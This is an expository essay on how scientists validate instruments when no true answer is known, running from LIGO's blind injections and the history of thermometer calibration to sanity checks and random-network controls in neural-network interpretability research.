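LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves in 2015, measures tiny differences in length between two long arms with mirrors at their ends. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) describes how physicists imitate a wave by moving one of the mirrors. They calculate the signal that an event such as the merger of two black holes should produce, then vary the power of an extra laser so that the pressure of its light moves the mirror to match. This procedure, called a hardware injection, tests everything from the mirror to the final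 analysis. Physicists can also add simulated signals to the data with software, which allows many more trials but bypasses the detector.

On the similarity premise, Biwer and colleagues say that the detector does not respond to a moved mirror exactly as it does to a wave, but that physicists understand the difference and it matters only at high frequencies. The laser also pushes on the hanging mirror, which a wave does not do. And the laser is too weak to imitate some high-frequency signals, including the end of a merger between two neutron stars about 326 million light years away. The LIGO physicists could base their account of these differences on a well-tested theory and a thorough understanding of their instrument. Weber's critics had no comparably detailed account of how their pulses differed from a wave, since nobody had yet detected one.

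Analysts usually know when a signal is injected, but in a blind injection, a few members of the collaboration add one secretly. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) describes an early version, in which the number of secret signals was small and "possibly zero". The analysts did not learn whether there were any until they had finished their search, so they could not assume that there was something to find or that a promising candidate was fake.

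On 16 September 2010, the detectors registered a strong signal that looked like a merger of two black holes or neutron stars. Physicists nicknamed it the Big Dog. According to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's account, they estimated that noise would produce such a coincidence only once in 7,000 years. They looked for an instrumental fault that could explain it, asked astronomers to search for an afterglow, and wrote a paper announcing the discovery. The collaborations voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to publish. On 14 March 2011, they opened an envelope and learned that the signal was a blind injection.

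The exercise tested the physicists' judgement as well as their equipment. Everyone accepted that the envelope contained the correct result, so the collaborations, like the laser builders in Collins's study, could test their combined skill without having to write that skill down.

The analysts thought the signal came from two black holes, but the injection team had simulated a black hole and a neutron star in a different part of the sky. Within hours, the physicists traced both discrepancies to the injection software, which had used an outdated signal model and the wrong sign for one detector. Once they corrected for these errors, the analysis gave the right answers.

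The outdated model created a small difference between the injected signal and the analysts' models, which was enough to make a neutron star look like a black hole. If real waves differed from the models in a similar way, physicists could make the same mistake and would have no envelope to check their answer against. The injection team and the analysts also relied on general relativity to work out what a merger should look like. Doboszewski and Elder (2025) argue in *How Theory-laden are Observations of Black Holes?* that simulations based on general relativity let physicists extract more information from the data, but that some uses of them risk circular reasoning. An injected signal that obeys general relativity can't test whether the analysis would recognise a signal that violates it.

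LIGO made no blind injections during the observing run that produced the 2015 detection, and Biwer and colleagues report no plans for more. Instead, after finding a candidate, physicists repeatedly inject signals that resemble it. This makes the similarity premise easier to defend, because they can copy a signal they have recorded. The injections show that the equipment and analysis respond correctly to that movement of the mirrors, but not that a gravitational wave caused the original movement.

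### Strategies that need no known signal

Franklin has never relied on calibration alone, and one of his other strategies is to eliminate plausible sources of error. Scientists who reported electric discharges in Saturn's rings, for example, argued that faulty data transmission, lightning, dust and interactions with Saturn's surroundings could not explain the signal. This strategy needs no surrogate, so it avoids the similarity premise, but it requires a complete enough list of alternatives. It is also less useful when an experiment finds nothing, because the instrument may be insensitive to the phenomenon, and ruling that out usually takes a known signal.

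A result is also more credible if it has a structure that a fault would be unlikely to produce. Galileo's early telescope might have created false spots of light near Jupiter, but it is very implausible that those spots would have eclipsed one another and moved like a small planetary system, in agreement with Kepler's third law. This argument does not need a surrogate either, but people must be able to recognise the pattern as more than an artefact.

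The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed comparing independent instruments. Biologists see the same pattern of small dots, called dense bodies, in cells whether they use an electron microscope or several kinds of light microscope. These instruments work in different ways and have different faults, so Hacking thinks it would be a preposterous coincidence if they all produced the same false pattern. The comparison depends much less on the similarity premise, because each microscope examines the disputed object itself, but it assumes that the instruments do not share a fault. Weber's two bars could not support each other in this way, because they were the same kind of detector and he analysed both using the same method.

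Agreement between instruments may also count for less than Hacking thinks. Robert Hudson, another philosopher whose work Yetman summarises, argues that in dark matter research such agreement adds little justification by itself. He prefers what he calls targeted testing, in which scientists choose a second technique to settle a specific question that the first left open. The two views are compatible in practice, because an instrument chosen for lacking the first one's suspected fault is also independent of it in the way that matters most.

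Hacking's other argument is from intervention. A biologist looking at a cell through a microscope can inject fluid into it or stain it, predict how its shape or colour should change, and check whether the image shows that change. A successful prediction supports both the microscope and the observation. Of all these strategies, intervention depends least on the similarity premise, because the experimenter produces a known change in the object under study. But the known change may still differ from the feature in dispute. A microscope that correctly shows a cell swelling could still produce false dots inside it. Intervention also requires access to the object, which physicists studying a pair of distant black holes do not have.

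Scientists can sometimes settle the matter with facts that both sides already accept. *Calibrating Chromatography* (2022) argues that the botanist Mikhail Tswett did this in the early twentieth century, when he used chromatography, then a new technique, to separate plant pigments. According to the paper, he showed that the technique was reliable for chlorophyll by appealing to material facts that chemists of the time shared, without relying on a theory or a standard calibration experiment. The paper makes this claim only for chlorophyll, so using the technique on another substance would need a further argument.

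## The same circle in interpretability

Collins's argument applies to interpretability with one change, in the premise about skill. Take the claim that a direction in a language model's activations represents "this user is a novice":

1. The claim counts as correct only if it comes from a working method that someone has applied properly.
2. Checking that the method ran as designed does not show that it works. A probe can be accurate, and an SAE can reconstruct activations closely, while the label on the feature is wrong.
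3. This leaves the results as the test. A working method is one that returns correct claims.
4. For an ordinary language model, nobody knows independently which claims are correct, because people use the method to find out.
5. So no criterion independent of the disputed claims settles whether the method works.

Collins based his second premise on tacit knowledge, which matters less in interpretability because a method is mostly code that anyone can read and rerun. Researchers still use judgement to choose the layer, the example sentences and the dictionary size. The premise holds anyway, because even a complete checklist for using the method would not show that its output describes the network correctly.

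The circle also occurs at a second level, in the metrics used to rank methods. Researchers rely on proxy metrics, such as the automated interpretability score, because they can't check a method's claims directly. A proxy metric is also an instrument, and its score is meant to measure a hidden quantity, which is how well an SAE has found the features the network uses. To validate the metric, researchers would have to check whether better SAEs get higher scores, which requires already knowing which SAEs are better. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audits several of these metrics and notes that the unknown "true features" make a direct audit difficult.

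An error at the second level affects the first, because researchers who keep the SAE designs with the best scores are selecting for whatever the metric responds to. It could also affect judgements about models. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability could help people evaluate models if they can trust it, for example by detecting faulty mechanisms behind outputs that look fine. Those judgements would then depend on a method that researchers chose using a metric.

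### How a method gains credit for agreeing with people

An example with invented numbers shows how expectations affect trust in a method. Suppose researchers use a method to test whether a network has a certain feature, and the method is equally likely to be good or bad. A good method returns "present" 90% of the time when the feature is there and 10% of the time when it is not. A bad one returns "present" 60% of the time in both cases.

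If the researchers think the feature is as likely to be there as not, they should expect a good method to return "present" with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. For a bad method, the probability is 0.6. After one "present" result, the probability that the method is good is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.6), or about 0.45. Their confidence in the method falls slightly because a bad method returns "present" more often.

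Suppose instead they were already 90% sure the feature was there. A good method would return "present" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so one "present" raises their confidence in the method to 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.6), or about 0.58. The output is the same as before, but it is now evidence for the method because it agrees with what they expected. Their confidence in the feature also rises, from 0.9 to about 0.95. If the method had returned "absent", their confidence in it would have dropped to 0.31.

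This reasoning is rational if the expectation is sound. If nine out of ten such features exist, agreement is some evidence of a good method. But if the expectation came from intuition, or from earlier results of similar methods, it may be wrong, and then the researchers will trust a method more for repeating their mistake and less for correcting it. More results may not help. A bad method that returned "present" 82% of the time, whether or not the feature existed, would match the rate they expect from a good one, so they could not tell the two apart however many results they collected on features they were 90% sure of.

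Testing a method on cases with known answers removes the dependence on expectation. If the researchers know that the feature is present and the method returns "present", the probability that the method is good rises from 0.5 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.60. If they know that the feature is absent and the method returns "absent", the probability rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or about 0.69. Passing both tests raises it to 0.77. The test with an absent feature is more informative here because bad methods in this example return "present" too often. There is evidence that some real methods have the same fault.

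### Saliency maps that looked right

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's classification. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the network's score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. A variant called guided backpropagation discards negative values while calculating the gradient, which produces better-looking pictures. Researchers often relied on visual appeal when developing these methods.

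In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on the network at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the labels but did no better than chance on new images, so they had learned nothing general about what the images showed.

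Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation gave almost the same maps even when the weights were random. Two other methods were harder to judge by eye. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after several blocks of layers had become random, although the positive and negative values were no longer related to the original ones. Some of the maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that uses neither a network nor training data.

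Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, explain why people found such maps convincing. Gradient-based methods tend to emphasise edges, and people notice edges too, so the maps look reasonable whatever the network is doing. Leavitt and Morcos write that the methods gave "the answer we wanted to hear", and the method in the invented example gained credit in the same way. They also cite an experiment in which saliency maps did not help people predict how a network would answer questions about images.

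Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that if a method's output stays the same when the network changes, the method can't help anyone debug the network. They didn't need to know the correct map for any image to test this. This avoids Collins's circle, because people can reject a method without agreeing on even one correct result.

Still, the verdict on guided backpropagation depended partly on the choice of images. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A trained and an untrained network might both respond to it, and a faithful method would then give similar maps for both. So they built tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the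 espresso for a network trained on this task, but highlighted both objects for one with random weights. The method is therefore at least partly sensitive to the network, although on the images that Adebayo and colleagues used, its maps still could not show whether the network had learned anything.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes two problems with the test. First, random noise gets an excellent score because two unrelated noise maps are not similar. Second, when experimenters randomise only the upper layers, the lower layers keep what they learned. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can make the network respond to it. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation, but this similarity can lower the method's score.

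Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with another test of saliency maps, in which experimenters blur patches of the image to see whether the prediction changes as much as the map implies. Guided backpropagation did poorly on the randomisation test but clearly better than the gradient methods on the blurring test. This is an example of the second level of the circle, since two proxy metrics gave conflicting rankings and nobody had the correct maps to decide between them. Binder and colleagues accept that a good method must be sensitive to the network's weights, but they object to using the randomisation test to rank methods or as the only reason to reject one.

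### Interpretable features in untrained networks

Language models pose a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Some copies had weights drawn from a distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and others had the models' actual weights from before training.

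For each SAE, Heap and colleagues calculated automated interpretability scores for 100 random dictionary entries, using a version in which the second language model judges whether marked words activated the entry. As a further control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or parts of words at the input. They drew new noise each time a word occurred, so the model received no consistent information about any word.

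In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower. Two earlier studies had also found differences between trained and random networks, one in single-layer language models and the other in models trained on chess games. The automated score therefore separates trained from random networks in some settings, but it did so least well in the study's largest model, which is the closest to the models people most want to understand.

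Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models with a simple additional measurement of how widely each entry's activation was spread over different words. In the trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features. In the random models, entries mostly responded to one word or a few. An entry that is active only on "starting" is easy to describe accurately, so its description deserves a high score, but that score is not evidence that the network has learned something.

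It makes sense that a random network has such entries. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z lists the values of properties of the text, nearly all of them zero, and each column of D is the direction for one property. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the same few properties are still active, and an SAE may be able to recover them. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. In simulations with small random networks, Heap and colleagues found some evidence that these steps preserve the structure or even make activations look sparser than the input. They conclude that an SAE may describe a random network faithfully, because the network really does carry information about words forward.

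### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines the active dictionary entries, and a decoder, which holds a direction for each entry. In one baseline, the researchers fixed the directions at random values and trained only the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights. In a third, they let each direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

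The main experiment used a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, and dictionaries with 73,728 entries. Besides the similar interpretability scores mentioned earlier, there were three other comparisons. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs activations. Probing measures how accurately a classifier can recognise a concept from a single dictionary entry, where guessing would give 0.5. Causal editing tests whether experimenters can use the entries to change one fact and leave others alone, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while it still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French". These are the results for one common SAE design:

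| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions stay near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches fully trained SAEs on every metric, so Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate such results when they say that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. The baseline that comes closest on probing is the worst at editing. Over three training runs of each SAE, the fully trained versions were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

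The baseline with the best editing score is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random starting point is nearly at right angles to almost any given direction, so training could move an entry substantially towards a real feature. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 to about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64.

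The metrics do respond to training, but mostly random dictionaries score almost as high as trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that these dictionaries do well on probing because some of their tens of thousands of entries will correlate with any given concept by chance. They are criticizing the metrics, not SAEs in general. If a new design did much better than these baselines, they would count that as stronger evidence that it had found real features.

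### Treating explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first released in December 2025, proposes to make such comparisons routine. It treats an explanation as a statistical estimate inferred from a limited record of a network's computation, so researchers should report its uncertainty and test it against specific alternatives. Researchers usually ask whether an explanation fits the network well, and the paper proposes that they also ask how well the same analysis would have fitted a network that lacked the mechanism.

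The basic test works as follows. Researchers apply a method to the trained network and calculate a score T, such as a probe's accuracy. They then make B random versions of the network, repeat the whole analysis on each, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1).

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05. The test can therefore take little compute.

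The paper applies it to BERT, an older language model, using 100 random versions of the model. Probes classified film reviews as positive or negative, using 1,000 sentences. At every layer, probes on the trained model did much better than guessing but not significantly better than probes on the random versions. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat those on the random versions only in the middle layers. The other layers can still contain information about grammar, because much of it is already in the embeddings and survives the random layers.

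A third experiment tested the claim that language models represent geography. Probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations on their names. The probes explained about 45% of the variation in location from the embeddings alone, before any layer had processed them, and about 38% after the embeddings had passed through random layers. Probes on the final layers of the trained model did clearly better than those on the random layers. The results support a weaker version of the claim, because most of the information the probes could recover was already in the embeddings.

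Besides fully randomising the weights, researchers can randomise a single block of layers, shuffle the labels, or use a version of the model from partway through training. Each comparison tests something different, so the paper recommends that researchers report which one they used. It also recommends showing how much the explanation changes with the data, the random seed and the choices made in the analysis. But the paper calls protection against dead-salmon results a low bar, since several incompatible explanations may all pass the comparison with random networks.

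### What a negative control assumes

Calibration with a surrogate signal depends on the similarity premise, and using a negative control depends on similar assumptions. The control must lack what researchers are looking for but otherwise resemble the ordinary network in every respect that affects the method.

Whether a random network meets the first condition depends on the claim. If researchers claim only that a model's activations carry information about whether a user sounds like a novice, a random network is not a negative control, because the claim may well be true of it. If they claim that the model has learned to estimate expertise, a random network is a suitable control, because it has learned nothing. Many disputes about random networks probably arise because people switch between these two claims without noticing.

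The second condition is harder to meet. In the study by Heap and colleagues, random weights on the same scale as the trained ones produced SAE measurements closer to the trained model's than the model's own initial weights did. The result of a comparison may depend on how the experimenters randomise the network. It also depends on how difficult the control is. The automated interpretability score easily distinguishes a trained model from one that receives pure noise, and the sentiment probe easily beats guessing. Someone who reported only these controls would conclude that both the score and the probe had passed.

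Researchers can defend a control by explaining what it holds fixed. In the geography experiment, the random versions of the model kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them, so the comparison isolated what those layers had learned. Such a control is easier to defend than a surrogate signal for gravitational waves was in Weber's time, because the experimenters know exactly which numbers they changed. They still have to argue that the method responds to the missing mechanism and not to a side effect of the change.

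If the control is sound, failing it is strong evidence against a method. In the invented example, if the method reported "present" for a feature known to be absent, the probability that the method is good would fall from 0.5 to 0.14. A failure refutes the inference from a good score to a learned mechanism, but the mechanism may still exist. For example, BERT may have learned something about sentiment even though a simple probe does no better on BERT than on random networks.

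Passing a negative control establishes much less. A method that always returned "absent" would pass every one, just as noise passes the randomisation test for saliency maps. To show that a method can detect something, researchers need a case in which they know it is present. A pass also doesn't show that the label is right. To distinguish a feature for expertise from a feature for how well a job title fits the question, researchers would need a network that had learned only one of them, or inputs on which the two activate differently.

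### Is the circle weaker than Weber's?

Interpretability researchers have advantages that Weber and his critics lacked. If they share a network's weights and their code, they can repeat an analysis exactly, and if two teams get different results, they can compare the calculations step by step until they find out why. Physicists could not copy Weber's detector exactly, and every copy raised new doubts about the experimenters' skill. Interpretability researchers can also make as many networks as they want without the mechanism they are looking for, whereas Weber could not shield his bars from gravitational waves to see what they would register without them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* counts full access, unrestricted intervention and the ability to construct such comparisons as advantages over other sciences.

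These advantages largely remove the endless series of checks on each team's skill, but they don't remove the circle that causes it. Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and exact access makes them much easier to reproduce. But an exact repetition also reproduces every fault in the method. If the sentences used to train a probe don't separate expertise from confidence, every repetition will produce a probe that mixes up the two.

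General relativity gave Weber's critics an independent reason to think that his detection rate was far too high. Interpretability researchers have no comparable theory that predicts which features a language model should have, so when they are 90% sure of finding a feature, they usually rely on intuition or earlier interpretability results.

Individual disputes are easier to settle when experiments are easy to run. Weber's critics had to build or modify detectors to test some of his suggestions. Someone who suspects that a "novice" feature really tracks confidence can write sentences by confident beginners and hesitant experts and run them through the same network. If the score follows confidence, the original label is wrong, and the researcher can show this without a complete list of the network's features. A score that follows expertise rules out the confidence explanation, but there may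 be other explanations that nobody has thought of.

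## How thermometers were validated without a known temperature

The first thermometer makers could not check their instruments against the true temperature, because nobody could measure it without a thermometer. Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* (2004) explains how scientists came to trust thermometers anyway. In an interview for The HPS Podcast, *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang recalls casually asking how we know our thermometers are correct, then running into "a really serious circularity".

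### The problem of nomic measurement

A mercury thermometer shows only how far a liquid has risen in a tube. To turn this into a temperature, makers marked the level in melting ice as 0 and the level in boiling water as 100, then divided the distance between them into equal degrees. The equal division assumes that mercury expands by the same amount for every degree. Chang calls the difficulty of testing such an assumption the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "concerning laws"). NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, lays it out in four steps:

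1. We want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. We can't observe X directly, so we infer it from a quantity Y that we can observe, such as the height of the mercury.
3. The inference requires a law that gives X as a function of Y, X = f(Y).
4. We can't discover or test the form of f by experiment, because we would need to know the values of X as well as Y.

We would need a thermometer we already trust to test directly whether mercury expands uniformly with temperature, because the obvious test is to plot its volume against the real temperature and see whether the points form a straight line. A good theory of heat could also tell us how mercury expands, but establishing that theory would also require a trustworthy thermometer. The problem resembles Collins's circle, with an untested law in place of an experimenter's unproven skill.

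The choice of liquid makes a large difference. These are the readings, in °C, of three thermometers that agree at 0 and 100:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Water is easy to reject as a thermometer fluid because it contracts as it warms from 0 to about 4 °C, so a water thermometer moves in the wrong direction over that range. Mercury and alcohol both keep rising as they warm, but their readings differ. If we took either one as the standard, it would be perfectly regular by definition, and we would attribute the difference to the other.

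Even the two fixed points were hard to establish. Water can become hotter than its usual boiling point without bubbling, and the reading also depended on the vessel and the thermometer's position. Henry Cavendish advised exposing the thermometer only to the steam, according to the NYU notes. Experimenters could check whether steam gave a steadier result before they had a trustworthy scale, since they only had to see whether the thermometer's liquid kept returning to the same level. But they couldn't use this check to validate the degrees between the fixed points.

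According to *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013), the physicist Ernst Mach thought there was no fact about which liquid expands most uniformly. He held that "equal intervals of temperature" has no definite meaning until people choose a standard liquid, and that the choice is a convention. Operationalists go further and say that each type of thermometer defines its own quantity. The problem of nomic measurement arises for realists, who believe that temperature is an objective property and that at most one of the three columns can be right.

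Allan Franklin and colleagues suggested a simpler answer in 1989, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* recounts. An experimenter who uses a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated can avoid the apparent circularity by first calibrating it against a gas thermometer of a kind that does not rely on thermal expansion. This requires a gas thermometer the experimenter already trusts, and before the 1840s nobody had a conclusive argument for trusting one.

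### De Luc's mixtures

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc published the results of a test that seemed to produce known temperatures without a thermometer. Equal amounts of water at 0 °C and 100 °C, mixed in an insulated vessel, should reach 50 °C, so a correct thermometer should read 50 in the mixture. Other proportions should give other temperatures.

De Luc used a scale on which water boils at 80. In a mixture that he calculated to be at 40, mercury read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, saturated salt water 34.9, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. Mercury was the closest of all the liquids he tried, and he considered it naturally suited to thermometers.

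De Luc's calculation assumed that the hot water loses as much heat as the cold water gains, and that water's specific heat, the heat needed to warm a given quantity by one degree, is the same at every temperature. If the specific heat instead rose steadily by 10% between 0 °C and 100 °C, the hot water would release more heat in cooling by one degree than the cold water needs to warm by one degree, and the mixture would end up at about 51.2 °C. A thermometer that read exactly 50 °C would then pass his test but be wrong.

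To check whether the specific heat is constant, De Luc would have had to measure it at different temperatures, which requires a thermometer. Theories of heat at the time could not settle the matter either. Most described heat as a material substance called caloric, but they disagreed about what happened to caloric in a mixture.

In 1808, John Dalton followed William Irvine's version of the caloric theory, in which the caloric in a body equals its heat capacity multiplied by its absolute temperature. Dalton said that hot and cold water shrink slightly when mixed, and inferred that their heat capacity falls too. The same amount of caloric would then produce a higher temperature, just as the same amount of water stands higher in a narrower bucket. Dalton therefore concluded that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated.

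René-Just Haüy had reached the opposite conclusion in 1803. In his theory, some of the caloric that enters a body makes it expand without making it warmer. This expansion takes up more caloric at low temperatures, where the molecules are closer together and attract each other more strongly. This made the mixtures cooler than De Luc had calculated. Dalton commented that mixing water to find the true mean temperature was "of little use" until people knew whether the specific heat was constant.

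Caloric theorists had more confidence in gases, because they thought the attraction between gas molecules was too weak to complicate their expansion. In 1802 Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac and Dalton each found that all gases expand by the same fraction when heated by the same amount. But Chang points out that even if a gas's volume depends only on temperature, the relation need not be linear.

In 1821, Pierre-Simon Laplace tried to prove that the volume of a gas at constant pressure is proportional to its temperature. He wrote ρ for the density of the gas and c for the free caloric in each molecule, which repels the caloric in other molecules. He argued that the pressure is P = K₁ρ²c². He took temperature to be the density of caloric in the space between molecules, which he argued is T = K₂ρc². K₁ and K₂ are constants, and combining the two equations gives P = (K₁/K₂)ρT. Since density is inversely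 proportional to volume, the volume at constant pressure is proportional to T.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion is only as well supported as the two starting equations. Nobody could check those equations, because nobody could measure the density of caloric in empty space. Physicists later abandoned the idea of caloric.

### Regnault's test of comparability

Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, asked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, which he could check without a theory of heat. A thermometer that gives the true temperature must at least always give the same reading in the same circumstances, so all thermometers of an accurate type must agree. Regnault called this agreement comparability.

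He compared mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass. All of them agreed at 100 °C, because their makers had set them to, but they drifted apart above it. These are the readings for two of them:

| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 |
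| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

The air thermometer is used here only to show when the two mercury thermometers were equally hot. Even if its readings were wrong, the mercury thermometers differed by 6.5 degrees in the last row, so at least one of them had to be wrong.

Regnault then compared air thermometers that contained air at different densities. These thermometers measure temperature by the pressure of trapped air. At the melting point of ice, the pressure was about 763 millimetres of mercury in one and 583 in the other. At the hottest point in the series, one read 339.68 °C and the other 339.39 °C, and this difference of 0.29 degrees was the largest he found between them.

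Some gases gave different readings from air. When an air thermometer read 320.68 °C, one filled with sulphur dioxide read 317.73 °C. Regnault concluded that the air thermometer was the only instrument anyone could use with confidence above 100 °C.

Regnault's test was stronger than De Luc's because it relied on fewer assumptions. De Luc tested the thermometer together with the constancy of specific heat and the conservation of heat, so any of the three could have caused a bad result. Duhem described this difficulty for failed predictions in general. Regnault measured the same temperature more than once and checked whether the readings agreed, which required almost no further assumptions about heat. Chang calls this minimalist overdetermination.

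### What comparability left open

Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* says Regnault showed that the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals, not that it was ultimately correct. He did not show that air expands uniformly with temperature, and he tested the thermometer only up to about 340 °C, as the NYU notes point out.

Comparability tests can show that a type of thermometer gives consistent readings, but they could not have shown that air expands uniformly. If we relabel every air thermometer by replacing each reading t with t²/100, the new scale still has 0 at melting ice and 100 at boiling water, but the old 50 becomes 25. Any two thermometers that agreed before the change also agree after it, so comparing them cannot show which scale has equally spaced degrees.

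The result also depends on what counts as one type of thermometer. A defender of mercury could have excluded the crystal thermometers by saying that only mercury in ordinary glass was a proper thermometer. This would have removed the disagreement in the table, but the standard would then have depended on a recipe for glass. The air thermometer needed such a restriction less, since Regnault could reduce the density of the air by about a quarter with little effect.

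Regnault also used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometers, although he was about to discredit them. Thin tubes connected the heated bulb to the pressure gauge, and he had to know the temperature of the air in these tubes to correct for it. Chang gives four reasons why this was legitimate:

- The tubes contained little air, so an error in their temperature had little effect on the result.
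- Mercury thermometers were not seriously wrong at the low temperatures in the tubes.
- Mercury and air thermometers agreed well between 0 and 100 °C and somewhat above.
- Regnault was testing whether the final readings agreed, and did not have to justify each step that produced them.

To see how much the first reason matters, suppose (with invented numbers) that the tubes have one hundredth of the bulb's volume, the bulb is at 327 °C and the tubes are at 27 °C. An error of one degree in the tubes' temperature then changes the final reading by only about 0.04 degrees.

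The last reason is weaker on its own. Regnault would have noticed a faulty correction that affected the two air thermometers differently, but they would still have agreed if it had shifted both by the same amount. His procedure was safe mainly because the correction was small.

### Epistemic iteration

Regnault used an imperfect instrument to help build a better one, which then showed what was wrong with the first. Chang thinks that much of science progresses this way and calls the process epistemic iteration. *Inventing Temperature*, as quoted in the NYU notes, defines it as a process in which people create "successive stages of knowledge, each building on the preceding one", to better achieve certain epistemic goals. They accept an existing system of knowledge as a starting point even though they may suspect it is imperfect.

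People noticed that liquid in a glass tube rose when they felt warmer and fell when they felt colder, so they thought the device registered warmth. Chang calls such a device a thermoscope if it has no numerical scale. Thermoscope readings sometimes contradicted people's sensations, and people began to trust the thermoscope over what they felt.

Chang uses an old experiment to explain why people had reason to trust a thermoscope over their sense of touch. Someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold water, then moves both to the same bucket of lukewarm water. The lukewarm water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope gives one reading. The thermoscope was more consistent, and people could see this without knowing the water's true temperature.

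Chang distinguishes two forms of progress by iteration. In enrichment, people keep the original system and add to it or refine it. For example, they put numbers on a thermoscope to make a thermometer, or extended a temperature scale to extreme heat and cold. In self-correction, they use the system to correct part of it. People used thermoscopes to correct the sensations that had originally justified them, and Regnault found defects in thermometers by comparing them. Chang compares self-correction to noticing the scratches on a pair of glasses while looking through them.

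An example from Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit's work shows how self-correction can succeed even though it can seem circular. Fahrenheit wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two fluids that began at different temperatures. The vessel absorbs or releases heat and so distorts the result, unless it is already at the temperature of the mixture, which is what he wanted to find out. Chang suggests starting with the vessel at a temperature halfway between those of the two fluids, measuring the mixture, setting the vessel to the measured temperature and repeating the experiment.

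Suppose that the mixture would be at 60 °C without the vessel, and that the vessel's heat capacity is a quarter of that of the fluids combined. If the vessel starts at 50 °C, the first mixture comes out at 58 °C. Starting the vessel at 58 °C gives a second mixture at 59.6 °C, and starting it at 59.6 °C gives a third at 59.92 °C. Each round removes four fifths of the remaining error. The experimenter can get as close to 60 °C as they like without knowing the answer in advance, though they have to trust the thermometer they are using.

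### The analogy with Newton's method

Mathematical iteration inspired Chang's idea, and Newton's method is a standard example. To find a number x for which f(x) = 0, we start with a guess x₀ and repeatedly calculate

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − f(xₙ)/f′(xₙ),

where f′ is the slope of f. To find the square root of 2, for example, we can use f(x) = x² − 2. A first guess of 1 leads to 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142, which is correct to four decimal places. The first guess was poor, but the procedure corrected it.

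The method can also fail. For f(x) = x³ − 2x + 2, a first guess of 0 leads to 1, and 1 leads back to 0, so the guesses alternate forever. The equation has a solution near −1.77, which a better first guess would find. For the cube root of x, each step doubles the distance from the solution at 0. If the slope is zero at the current guess, the next step is undefined.

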